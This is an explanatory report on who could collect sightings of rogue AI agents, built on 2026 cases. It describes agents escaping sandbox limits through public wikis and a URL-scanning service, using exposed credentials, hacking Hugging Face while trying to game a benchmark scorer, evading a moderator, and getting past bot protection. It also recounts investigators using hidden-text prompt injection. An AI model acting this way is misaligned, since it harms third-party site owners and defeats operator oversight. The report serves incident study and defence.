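# Who could collect sightings of autonomous AI agents into one picture

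## What counts as a sighting and what a clearinghouse does

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a given goal by finding and carrying out its own steps. A large language model usually chooses each step, which may be running code, opening web pages, writing to strangers or spending money. In 2026 outsiders began to notice agents in places where nobody seemed to have sent them. For example, in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents that had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access. The companies, victims, researchers and volunteers who noticed agents that year each saw only part of the activity.

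Which existing body could combine sightings of autonomous AI agents depends on what counts as a sighting. The vocabulary for this is new and comes partly from computer security and partly from accident prevention, two fields that sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

### Agents, operators and sightings

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the US government's working description of an agent. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write "AI". An agent has at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the ordinary software that gives the model tools to act with, and may contain other agents working under it.

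*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an ordinary chatbot fails, one question and answer may show everything that went wrong. An agent's failure stretches over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory reads and actions on other people's systems. A bystander who reports the failure typically sees only one part of that sequence.

The operator is the company or person running the agent. It is easily confused with the developer of the underlying model and the owner of any system the agent touches. Suppose a travel firm runs a booking agent on another company's model, and the agent visits an airline's website. The travel firm is the operator and knows what instructions the agent had, while the airline has only its own server logs.

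In practice, responsibility for an agent is less clear. In August 2026 a US appeals court ruled on a Perplexity agent that shops on Amazon for Perplexity's customers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the court left open whether a developer could be held responsible for its agent under other legal theories. The three US agencies rely on the word "operator" but leave it out of their list of definitions, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

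A sighting is anyone's observation that suggests an AI agent is acting outside what its operator instructed or allowed, whether or not it causes harm. Security analysts have long used the word in a slightly stricter sense. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, defines a sighting as a belief that someone saw a particular thing, and keeps it separate from the raw data. For example, "I saw this file" is data, but the file may be the reason for reporting "I saw this threat actor", which is a sighting. The reporter must name what they think they saw, but can leave out who saw it, where, and on what evidence, because those details may be sensitive and the report is still useful without them.

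In OASIS's simple example, *Sighting of an Indicator*, a company called Alpha finds a malicious web address and circulates a description of it. A second company, Beta, later spots the same address and reports back when, where and how often it appeared. This works because Alpha had already written down what to look for, which usually nobody has done for agents. On 14 October 2026, *Incident Investigations*, a page of notable agent activity published by the research organisation Transluce, carried a volunteer's entry about searches of historical newspapers across five archives, with the remark "Model and operator unknown." A typical sighting is like this one, with plenty of data and a tentative belief about what lies behind it.

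### What a sighting may turn out to be

Most official definitions of an AI incident start from harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm" events, and California's law SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm has occurred yet. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and leaves open two questions that any collector of reports would soon face: how to distinguish an incident from a near miss, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

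A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) describe a hazard as a flawed condition inside a system. When the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard can lead to an event that either causes harm or narrowly avoids causing it. Wei and Heim call both outcomes incidents, whereas the US agencies do not count near misses as incidents.

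A software vulnerability is a defect rather than an event like a sighting. Security teams give each publicly known vulnerability a number in a shared catalogue, CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw, and the vendor can then repair it. Sightings of agents have no such numbering, and often there is nothing to repair where the sighting happened. For example, an agent that writes on a wiki anyone may edit has not exploited a defect in the wiki.

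A reporting channel organised around offences and offenders is a poor fit for sightings of rogue agents, because a sighting is not necessarily a crime. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A rogue agent, however, may only be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) discusses the difficulty that the law assumes a human intended the break-in. Some legal experts told the Associated Press that criminal investigations of the summer's autonomous hacks would face an extremely high burden because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Civil suits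 remain possible.

### The control incident

The October 2026 document from NIST, the NSA and CISA sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last few cover reporting. The document's central term is "SI control incident", an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator had put in place to define the task or maintain human oversight. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not cause harm or affect anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

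A footnote distinguishes a control incident from the older term "cybersecurity incident", which in US law and NIST guidance is roughly an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is information or an information system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to. A person using a stolen password can cause a cybersecurity incident with no agent involved, and an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation can cause a control incident without a break-in. The distinction is a little less clear than the footnote makes it look, because the older definition also covers violations of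 security and acceptable-use policies, which could probably be read to include a good deal of agent misbehaviour.

Another footnote covers instructions from an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone hides commands in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them. The agencies define "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to act, so they treat the resulting actions as instructed. They treat a backdoor deliberately built into a model the same way. Neither a prompt injection nor such a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

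Drawing the line there is practical because the two kinds of incident need different investigations. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that security reporting assumes an attacker and a victim and tries to protect the AI system from outsiders, while safety reporting tries to protect outsiders from the AI system. After an injection, responders look for the attacker and the way in. After an uninstructed action there may be no attacker, so they have to examine the model's behaviour and whatever was supposed to contain it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from a NIST workshop in May 2026, had already classed prompt injection as an attack on AI, separate from harms that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. Unlike that category of harms, the October definition excludes misuse by the operator and includes actions that cause no harm.

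From the outside, though, a prompt-injected agent can look identical to a disobedient one, because the webmaster of a probed site cannot see what the agent read beforehand.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a retired teacher still pays for a gardening forum that nobody has used since 2019. One morning it holds four hundred new posts containing file paths, partial results and what look like requests for help with a calculation. Registration was open, so nobody broke in. The teacher has lost nothing, and it is hard to name a crime or a vulnerability. This is plainly a sighting. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes real counterparts on wikis and text-sharing sites. Whether it is also a control incident depends on what the operator had told the agents about outside communication, which the teacher cannot find out.

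Suppose a thief directs an agent to break into a dental clinic and copy its patient records, and it succeeds. This is a cybercrime and a cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident, because the agent did what its operator, the thief, told it to do. That holds even if the model developer's terms of service forbid such use, because the developer is not the operator. The clinic's technician, who sees only an intruder working at machine speed, might reasonably report a rogue agent, which would be a good sighting with the wrong explanation.

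The hardest case is one in which nobody intends harm. A freelancer sets up an agent to keep a small translation service online, gives it access to the service's earnings, and then gradually abandons the project and stops reading the agent's messages. A year later the agent is renting servers from three hosting companies and has copied itself onto all of them. It could be seen as still following its instructions, or as having overstepped an implicit limit, since nobody approved the copies and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of a control incident. The definition depends on limits that an operator imposed, but this operator set hardly any and has left. There is also no one to file a report, because the freelancer is no longer paying attention and each hosting company sees only one customer who pays the bills.

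A body that accepted only confirmed control incidents, or only crimes, would turn the teacher away and never hear about the servers. A clearinghouse has to accept reports before sorting them, and someone other than the reporter usually has to do the sorting.

### The five tasks of a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse receives reports from many sources, matches and checks them, and sends the combined result to those who need it. It has five tasks, which the gardening forum example can illustrate.

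1. Receive. The teacher needs somewhere to write to, and so does everyone else who has seen something similar. FIRST's *CSIRT Services Framework*, a guide from an international association of computer security response teams, ranks accepting reports as such a team's most important task. Automated monitoring does not replace it: Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.
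2. Check. Someone has to establish that the posts exist, save them before the teacher deletes them, and ask whether an agent wrote them at all. A spam script or a prank would explain some reports.
3. Match. The same phrases may have appeared on a university wiki two days earlier. Even a second report of a known event is worth having. In the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, Wei and Heim note, air traffic staff contributed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that other people had also sent in.
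4. Analyse. Which agent was it, who ran it, was it acting on instructions, and is this one event or several?
5. Send out. The operator needs to know, and so do other forum owners and perhaps a government. They need different things, and they need to know how sure the analysts are; Cable and colleagues, for example, mark their evidence as higher or moderate confidence.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a similar pipeline for response teams, consisting of collection, preparation, storage, analysis and distribution. It names five properties that make information usable: relevance, timeliness, accuracy, completeness and "ingestibility", meaning that the recipient's own systems can take it in. ENISA's list has no separate stage for matching, but a pipeline for agent sightings should probably have one, because so many reports won't name what was seen.

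Regulators, investigators and archives each do part of this work. A regulator also receives reports, but its power to compel and punish changes what people tell it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, note that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because a company will volunteer less if it could be fined for what it reports. An investigator picks a case and follows it as far as the evidence allows, while a clearinghouse has to deal with every report it receives, most of them briefly. An archive keeps a record for later readers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database in which each record links to public sources and any detail those sources don't support stays marked as missing. That is good practice for an archive, but a clearinghouse would have to ask for the missing details.

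### Mandate, trust and technical capacity

Cybersecurity agencies, the FBI's complaint centre, AI safety institutes, industry exchanges, public databases and independent investigators all have some claim to the role. Three tests apply to each.

A body's mandate is its legal or agreed authority to collect a given kind of report and act on it. The test here is whether a law, charter or published agreement allows the body to take a report of harmless but odd agent behaviour from someone who is not the operator. A mandate over cybersecurity incidents would cover the dental clinic, but it might not cover the forum and seems even less likely to cover the rented servers.

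Reporters trust the body if they expect it to protect them, use their reports and tell them what came of them. Surveys could measure that trust, but whether people send reports when they don't have to is better evidence. Wei and Heim find that the existing public AI databases lack buy-in from industry and government, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

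Technical capacity means the staff, data access and tools to check, match and attribute reports about agents. One test is whether the body has ever shown that two reports from different sources concerned the same agent or the same operator. Skilled staff are not enough for this, because the operator holds most of the data that would fully describe an agent. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, a full description may include the agent's permissions, memory, connected tools, messages and logs. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging rules apply, but the same researchers warn that a compromise planted bit by bit could go unrecognised for longer than that. A body that takes six months to match two sightings may also find that the logs are gone.

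## How independent investigators pieced together the sightings of 2026

Researchers and volunteers with no official role did much of the matching of sightings in 2026. They worked mostly from traces agents had left on public websites, though in one case an operator let outsiders read its internal records. The best-documented cases are a break-in at the company Hugging Face, a German wiki that agents used as a message board, a stream of odd requests on a web-scanning service, and a group of agents on Tencent's cloud.

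### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In mid-July 2026 its monitoring software flagged an intruder on its servers, and the company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents ran the intrusion from start to finish, taking many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company told law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not identify the model that powered the agents. It said the model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable one that had none.

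OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. It had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and did not know they had reached anyone else's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Willison (2026) dates this contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July OpenAI's security software flagged unusual account activity on the company's own systems, but nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face.

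The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Both companies had security teams and detailed logs, and they were already in contact, but for three days, until OpenAI made this request, they did not know they were looking at the same event.

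OpenAI had also seen an earlier part of this activity. According to Willison's timeline, agents had been leaving notes for one another since May on Artifactory, a storage server they could download software from. On 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages and had the flaw fixed. Four days later, the agents found another way to leave messages there.

The fullest account of what the agents were doing came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation by two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*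 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, about six weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and its creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answer, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly a search for clues about the scorer.

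Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own logs, which contained commands but not the reasoning behind them. The companies and METR had not found everything either. On 11 September, three people at a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June. They searched public scanning services and found a chain of shortened web links, each holding a scrap of code and the address of the next link. Over two weeks, they and several AI safety researchers collected the links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code.

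According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, the group notified Hugging Face on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September, and published a day later. Hugging Face recognised the code from its own investigation and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it had not known about these links. The links had been public for more than two months and contained access keys, which Hugging Face had revoked in July.

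### The German wiki and the sites found after it

DseWiki is a little-used German-language wiki for programmers, about 25 years old. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) dates the first successful post by an agent to 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and deleted them as spam, according to a timeline by Willison. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

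Hardly anyone knew of the activity for the rest of the summer. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials learned of it some weeks before it became public (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026). In late August Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd came across the wiki while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. On 4 September they and their colleagues published about 18,000 posts, most of them from DseWiki, in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted under 3,700 different names.

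The agents were answering rounds of research questions, and those that got a question early posted answers that others used later. OpenAI had apparently let them read the web but not write to it. However, the agents had found old websites where requesting a page in the right way is enough to change it, much as a visit can advance a visitor counter.

Three pieces of evidence linked the agents to OpenAI. About half of them had names that suggested a connection to the company. 98.5% of their edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the wiki repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI said at first it could not respond to a report it had not seen, since Reuters and the researchers had both declined to show it beforehand. It later confirmed that the agents were its own. The researchers still could not tell whether the tasks were part of training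 or testing. They thought this was probably a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Within a few hours of the posts' publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, was sharing more sites. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat platform Discord. The group soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

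*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 9 September 2026) compared the results of six individuals and groups. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group had finds it considered credible on 23. Most agreed on a core of wikis, text-storage sites and two university link shorteners. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008 and two personal websites belonging to Polish tech workers.

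Some of these finds involved access keys as well as messages. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, found that agents had picked up access keys that people left exposed online and used them to query the FBI's public crime statistics. Nolan describes how agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times, writing their queries and someone's access key into a log that anyone could read.

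Site owners were usually the last to hear. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria who hosts six of the affected wikis, first told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. He received an unsigned email a few hours after Reuters put its findings to the company. Satter and Seetharaman quote him as saying the email fell "considerably short" of what he expected. The University of Toronto heard from OpenAI shortly after the story came out.

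### Older traces on a scanning service

The website urlquery.net is meant for checking suspicious links. Someone submits a web address, the service opens it in its own browser, and a record of the visit usually becomes public. Agents with limited internet access could use the service to open pages, and later to run small programs of their own.

In a study published on 23 September, Cable and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents. They consider the evidence strong from 6 March. On that day, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a program into a web address. The same technique appears in thousands of requests from mid-April. The scans from November are simpler, and the researchers are less sure that the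 same agents made them.

They also found three attempts in May and June to break into websites holding public data: those of the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three began as ordinary searches for information, and the public records contain no sign that any of them worked. On the day the study came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, in what became known as the Medicare breach. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on the Australian institute and Data USA to the German wiki swarm, but not the one on the New Mexico library.

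### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

Five days after Transluce released its data, a new kind of traffic appeared on urlquery.net. Between 28 September and 8 October, agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, Alibaba's Chinese map service. They were trying to answer harmless questions, such as which entrance of a zoo most people navigate to. But when Amap blocked them, they tried to get past its bot protection, used access keys that other people had left in public code, and probed test servers not meant for the public. Most attempts failed.

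The Swarmchasers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. By 6 October, Slashdot's *Researchers Are Tracking a Chinese AI 'Agent Fleet'* (2026) had relayed a TechCrunch story that described the agents as apparently running on Tencent infrastructure. The full report, *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), was published on 14 October. It traces the agents' code to a sandbox (a closed computing environment) on Tencent's cloud that resembles the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models. The investigators call the group a fleet because they found no evidence that the agents coordinated, even though the agents behaved alike and seem to have shared some inputs.

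The fleet came to light after six days, and the Hugging Face attack became public six days after agents first tried to get in. The activity on the wiki took more than three months to come to light, and the activity on the scanning service more than six months, counting from 6 March. The difference probably came from how closely each site was watched, and had little to do with how well the agents hid. Hugging Face had software watching for intruders, and by late September people were watching urlquery.net. The wiki had only a moderator, who had no reason to think the spam was anything but spam.

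### How investigators matched the traces

Investigators made most of the matches by finding something unusual on one site and searching for it on others. Satter and Seetharaman describe searches for strings of text from the German wiki, and for usernames that were the same or nearly so. A long, strange page title is good evidence because two unconnected people are unlikely to invent the same one. A shared subject is weaker evidence, since people also look up statistics. Still, several text-storage sites held messages about the same obscure question on cancer in Iowa, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

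The scans on urlquery.net that resembled the wiki activity fell away on the same day that the wiki went quiet, which suggests that both came from a single group of agents that someone had switched off. Pages from before 4 September are better evidence than later ones, because from that date anybody could read the agents' names and phrases and copy them as a joke.

Internet addresses were of limited help because Azure rents computers to many customers, so an Azure address could point to OpenAI but also to others. The most decisive clues were details that only a few people could have had. Hugging Face and OpenAI compared notes and found that they had the same stolen credentials, and one of the link chains that the Parse group decoded referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory server.

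An investigator with the operator's records can also test how complete the picture is. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Investigators working from public traces cannot do the same, because they do not know how many traces there were. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters.

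*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security company Cisco Talos, describes the OpenAI-linked swarm activity as "fully traceable through public records". That claim seems too strong. Public records were enough to link many of the sites, but Cable and colleagues point out that agents could have used private scans or other routes that left nothing for outsiders to find.

### Where attribution failed

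Some of the agents on Tencent's cloud identified themselves as Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. Eicher and colleagues think they were probably mistaken, because a model trained on a lot of other models' output can pick up a name along with the style. If so, investigators who believed the agents would have accused the wrong company in the wrong country. On the German wiki, the agents' names did match the right company, but the investigators also had the network addresses and the staff visits as evidence.

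Hugging Face also guessed wrong at first, assuming in its disclosure that an attacker had chosen a model with no effective limits. The agents were mostly running on an unreleased research model inside a well-known laboratory, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Either case would have left much the same evidence on Hugging Face's servers.

Axios reported in September that volunteers had not traced most of the newly discovered sites to any company. It also reported that most of the sites had only a handful of posts and that much of the material lacked independent confirmation. Reuters could not verify each claim individually.

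Even with OpenAI's records, the METR team made mistakes. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of those agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators thought for a while that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

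### The investigators as a clearinghouse

The independent investigators do well on technical capacity. They have shown several times that traces from different places came from the same agents, which is a clearinghouse's hardest task. They also work fast, and some did so in their spare time. Von Arx's group took on part of the clearinghouse role when it collected other people's finds and counted the ones it thought credible.

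Independent investigators are free to look at behaviour that is odd but harmless and legal, so they could examine the gardening forum's four hundred strange posts. But they cannot make anybody answer. OpenAI did not directly tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used, and Vanderbilt did not reply. Elected politicians had trouble getting answers too. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the wiki story, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

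It is hard to say whether people would trust these groups with reports, because the investigators mostly found the traces themselves. They have no shared rule about whom to warn before publishing. The Parse group gave Hugging Face four days' notice and removed credentials, personal data and details of the company's systems. OpenAI had one day's notice of that report and was not shown the wiki report beforehand. There are decent reasons for not warning an operator, particularly one that has already kept quiet about the same event. But a company deciding whether to share its logs would want to know how the recipient will behave.

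The Tencent case raised the newer question of whether investigators should talk to agents that are still running. After the preliminary report came out, a message in one of the agents' online drop boxes suggested that the agents had read it. The Swarmchasers then added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that offered agents a service for fetching web data, supposedly by passing requests to another agent with a computer. The investigators and a Claude agent were actually answering, and they used the exchange to ask about the agents' tasks and surroundings. Eicher and colleagues believe this was the first time an outsider had communicated with a running rogue fleet.

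One agent told the investigators that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox, which matched the other evidence, but it refused to give technical details on security grounds. When they asked which model it was, it said only that it was an automated research agent. Before it described the sandbox, the investigators had checked three pieces of map data for it, and it then reported its task complete. They had therefore helped an agent finish the job for which the fleet was evading Amap's defences.

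The method also spoils evidence, because the hidden text was in effect a well-meant prompt injection, and anything an agent did after reading it might no longer count as uninstructed. A volunteer group can decide for itself that the information is worth that loss, but a clearinghouse that handled many cases would need a policy, and probably a way to reach the operator first.

METR got the inside information that the others lacked, but it did so by agreement with OpenAI, the company it was investigating. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

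Wijk and colleagues say their report discloses anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they add that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they were aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by the findings. A victim reading the report can't verify all of this.

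The limits on scope matter more for combining sightings, because they prevented the outside team with the best data from using it to compare cases. The agreement excluded the questions of whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face and whether the episode was part of a wider pattern. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some investigators inside OpenAI wanted to look into such a pattern and met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged investigation of the incident.

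It would also be hard to do this often. METR, which keeps its own public list of agent incidents, has set out what a full inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR estimates that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

Operators could save outsiders some of this work by publishing what they know. In September OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, and by 16 October, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases, mostly from May or June. Someone who finds strange posts from those months can now check them against the list. But the list covers only one company's agents, and that company decides what goes on it. It would not have helped anyone work out who was asking about zoo entrances in China.

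## What it takes to turn separate reports into one picture

To turn reports about agents into one picture, someone has to put them into a common form, check them, remove duplicates, link the ones that concern the same group of agents, find out who ran those agents, and estimate how much went unreported. A body that can do all six steps for a steady flow of reports has the technical capacity to be a clearinghouse. The investigators of 2026 managed most of the steps, but only for a few cases at a time.

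### A common record

Analysts can compare two reports only if both contain the same kinds of detail. The retired teacher with the abandoned gardening forum might fill in a record like this one:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | First post 03:12, last post 07:40, 9 June, server clock in UTC |
| Place seen | The forum's web address and the board with the posts |
| Behaviour | About 400 posts with file paths, partial results and requests for help with a calculation |
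| Traces | Full text of the posts, account names, internet addresses, server log |
| Suspected model and operator | Unknown |
| Confidence | High that the posts exist, moderate that software wrote them, low that the software was an AI agent |

The confidence entry has a separate rating for each claim because the teacher is sure about the posts but only guessing about their author. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry for the model and operator, and it is better than a guess, which someone might copy into the next report as a fact.

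The traces matter most for later matching. Reporters should copy them in full, because a description like "strange posts about a calculation" is too vague to search for on other websites. They should also copy them quickly, before they are deleted. According to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, DseWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters and another affected site only those of more than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Raw traces can include personal data and working access keys, so a clearinghouse would need a restricted copy for its analysts and a cleaned one for everyone else.

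Records also have to change as people learn more. According to the website breached.company, early reports on the Hugging Face break-in described a single agent working for roughly two days. By late August, the operator, the victim, the outside investigators and the supplier of the Artifactory software had all published accounts, and the reported figures had risen to hundreds of agents and four and a half days. Anyone who had compared other sightings with the early version would have had to redo the comparison.

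### Checking and false alarms

Checking a report means establishing that the traces are real and that an AI agent probably made them. A large intrusion leaves more traces than people can read through unaided. Hugging Face used AI to go through its log of the break-in and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on its own computers. A clearinghouse would probably need to do something similar, which would also keep reporters' access keys in-house.

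Small reports pose a different problem, because there may be many of them and most may be wrong. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) are true, and an automatic filter flags 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. It flags 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flagged reports are true. The other ten true reports are among the 9,415 it doesn't flag.

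Catching every true report would barely help the analysts, because it would raise the share of flagged reports that are true to only 17%. Flagging 1% of false reports instead of 5% would raise that share to 48%. A second check as good as the first, applied to the 585 flagged reports, would leave about 106, of which 81 would be true. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two filters that both look for odd page titles will wrongly flag the same prank.

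The result also depends on where the reports come from. If half of the 10,000 reports were true, about 95% of the flagged ones would be true. DseWiki was an easy case like this because it had seen about 20 edits in a decade, so a sudden flood of posts was very unlikely to come from its usual readers. On a busy forum, the same filter would mostly flag posts by people. A clearinghouse would have to set its filters separately for each kind of source and check a sample of reports from each to know how well the filters worked.

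### Duplicates and false merges

Several people may report one event, and their reports may disagree about basic facts. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. On 4 September 2026 it listed the German wiki twice. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) put the start of the activity in May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) put it in spring 2024. The activity actually began in May 2026. A program that matched reports by date would have counted two takeovers of the same wiki, about a year apart, and none in May 2026.

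Two days later the monitor made the opposite mistake. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face in one entry, although the researchers who found the posts think two different swarms were responsible.

Merging reports of two different events is probably a worse error than counting one event twice. A duplicate inflates the count, but somebody will usually notice it. After a false merge, an operator's explanation of one event can seem to settle both, so people stop looking into the other. Analysts can limit the damage by keeping every original report and storing the claim that two reports match as a separate entry, with its own evidence and confidence, so that they can withdraw it later.

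### Linking reports to one group of agents

Two reports of different events may concern the same agents. Shared phrases, usernames and timing helped investigators link such reports in 2026, but each kind of clue can mislead.

Names, for example, don't reliably distinguish one agent from another. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent called PHASEONE10841, which started the message board used in the Hugging Face attack. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived under a name that also began with PHASEONE. An outsider could easily have taken them for one agent. One agent could also be mistaken for several, since nothing stops it from using more than one name. The 3,700 names on DseWiki are therefore not a reliable count of the agents there.

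Agents can inherit stolen credentials from earlier agents, so a shared credential is weaker evidence than it seems that two reports describe the same agents. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents from a separate run, using a different internal model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store. They used it to make themselves administrators, so the same key turned up in both episodes.

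Two reports may be unrelated even if they share a developer, victim and method. On 26 May, OpenAI agents used Hugging Face access tokens that people had left exposed online and created a repository on the site. OpenAI agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials again in the July break-in. Anyone outside the company would have taken the May incident as preparation for the break-in. According to OpenAI's records, however, the May agents belonged to an unrelated research workload, and the company says it has no evidence of a connection.

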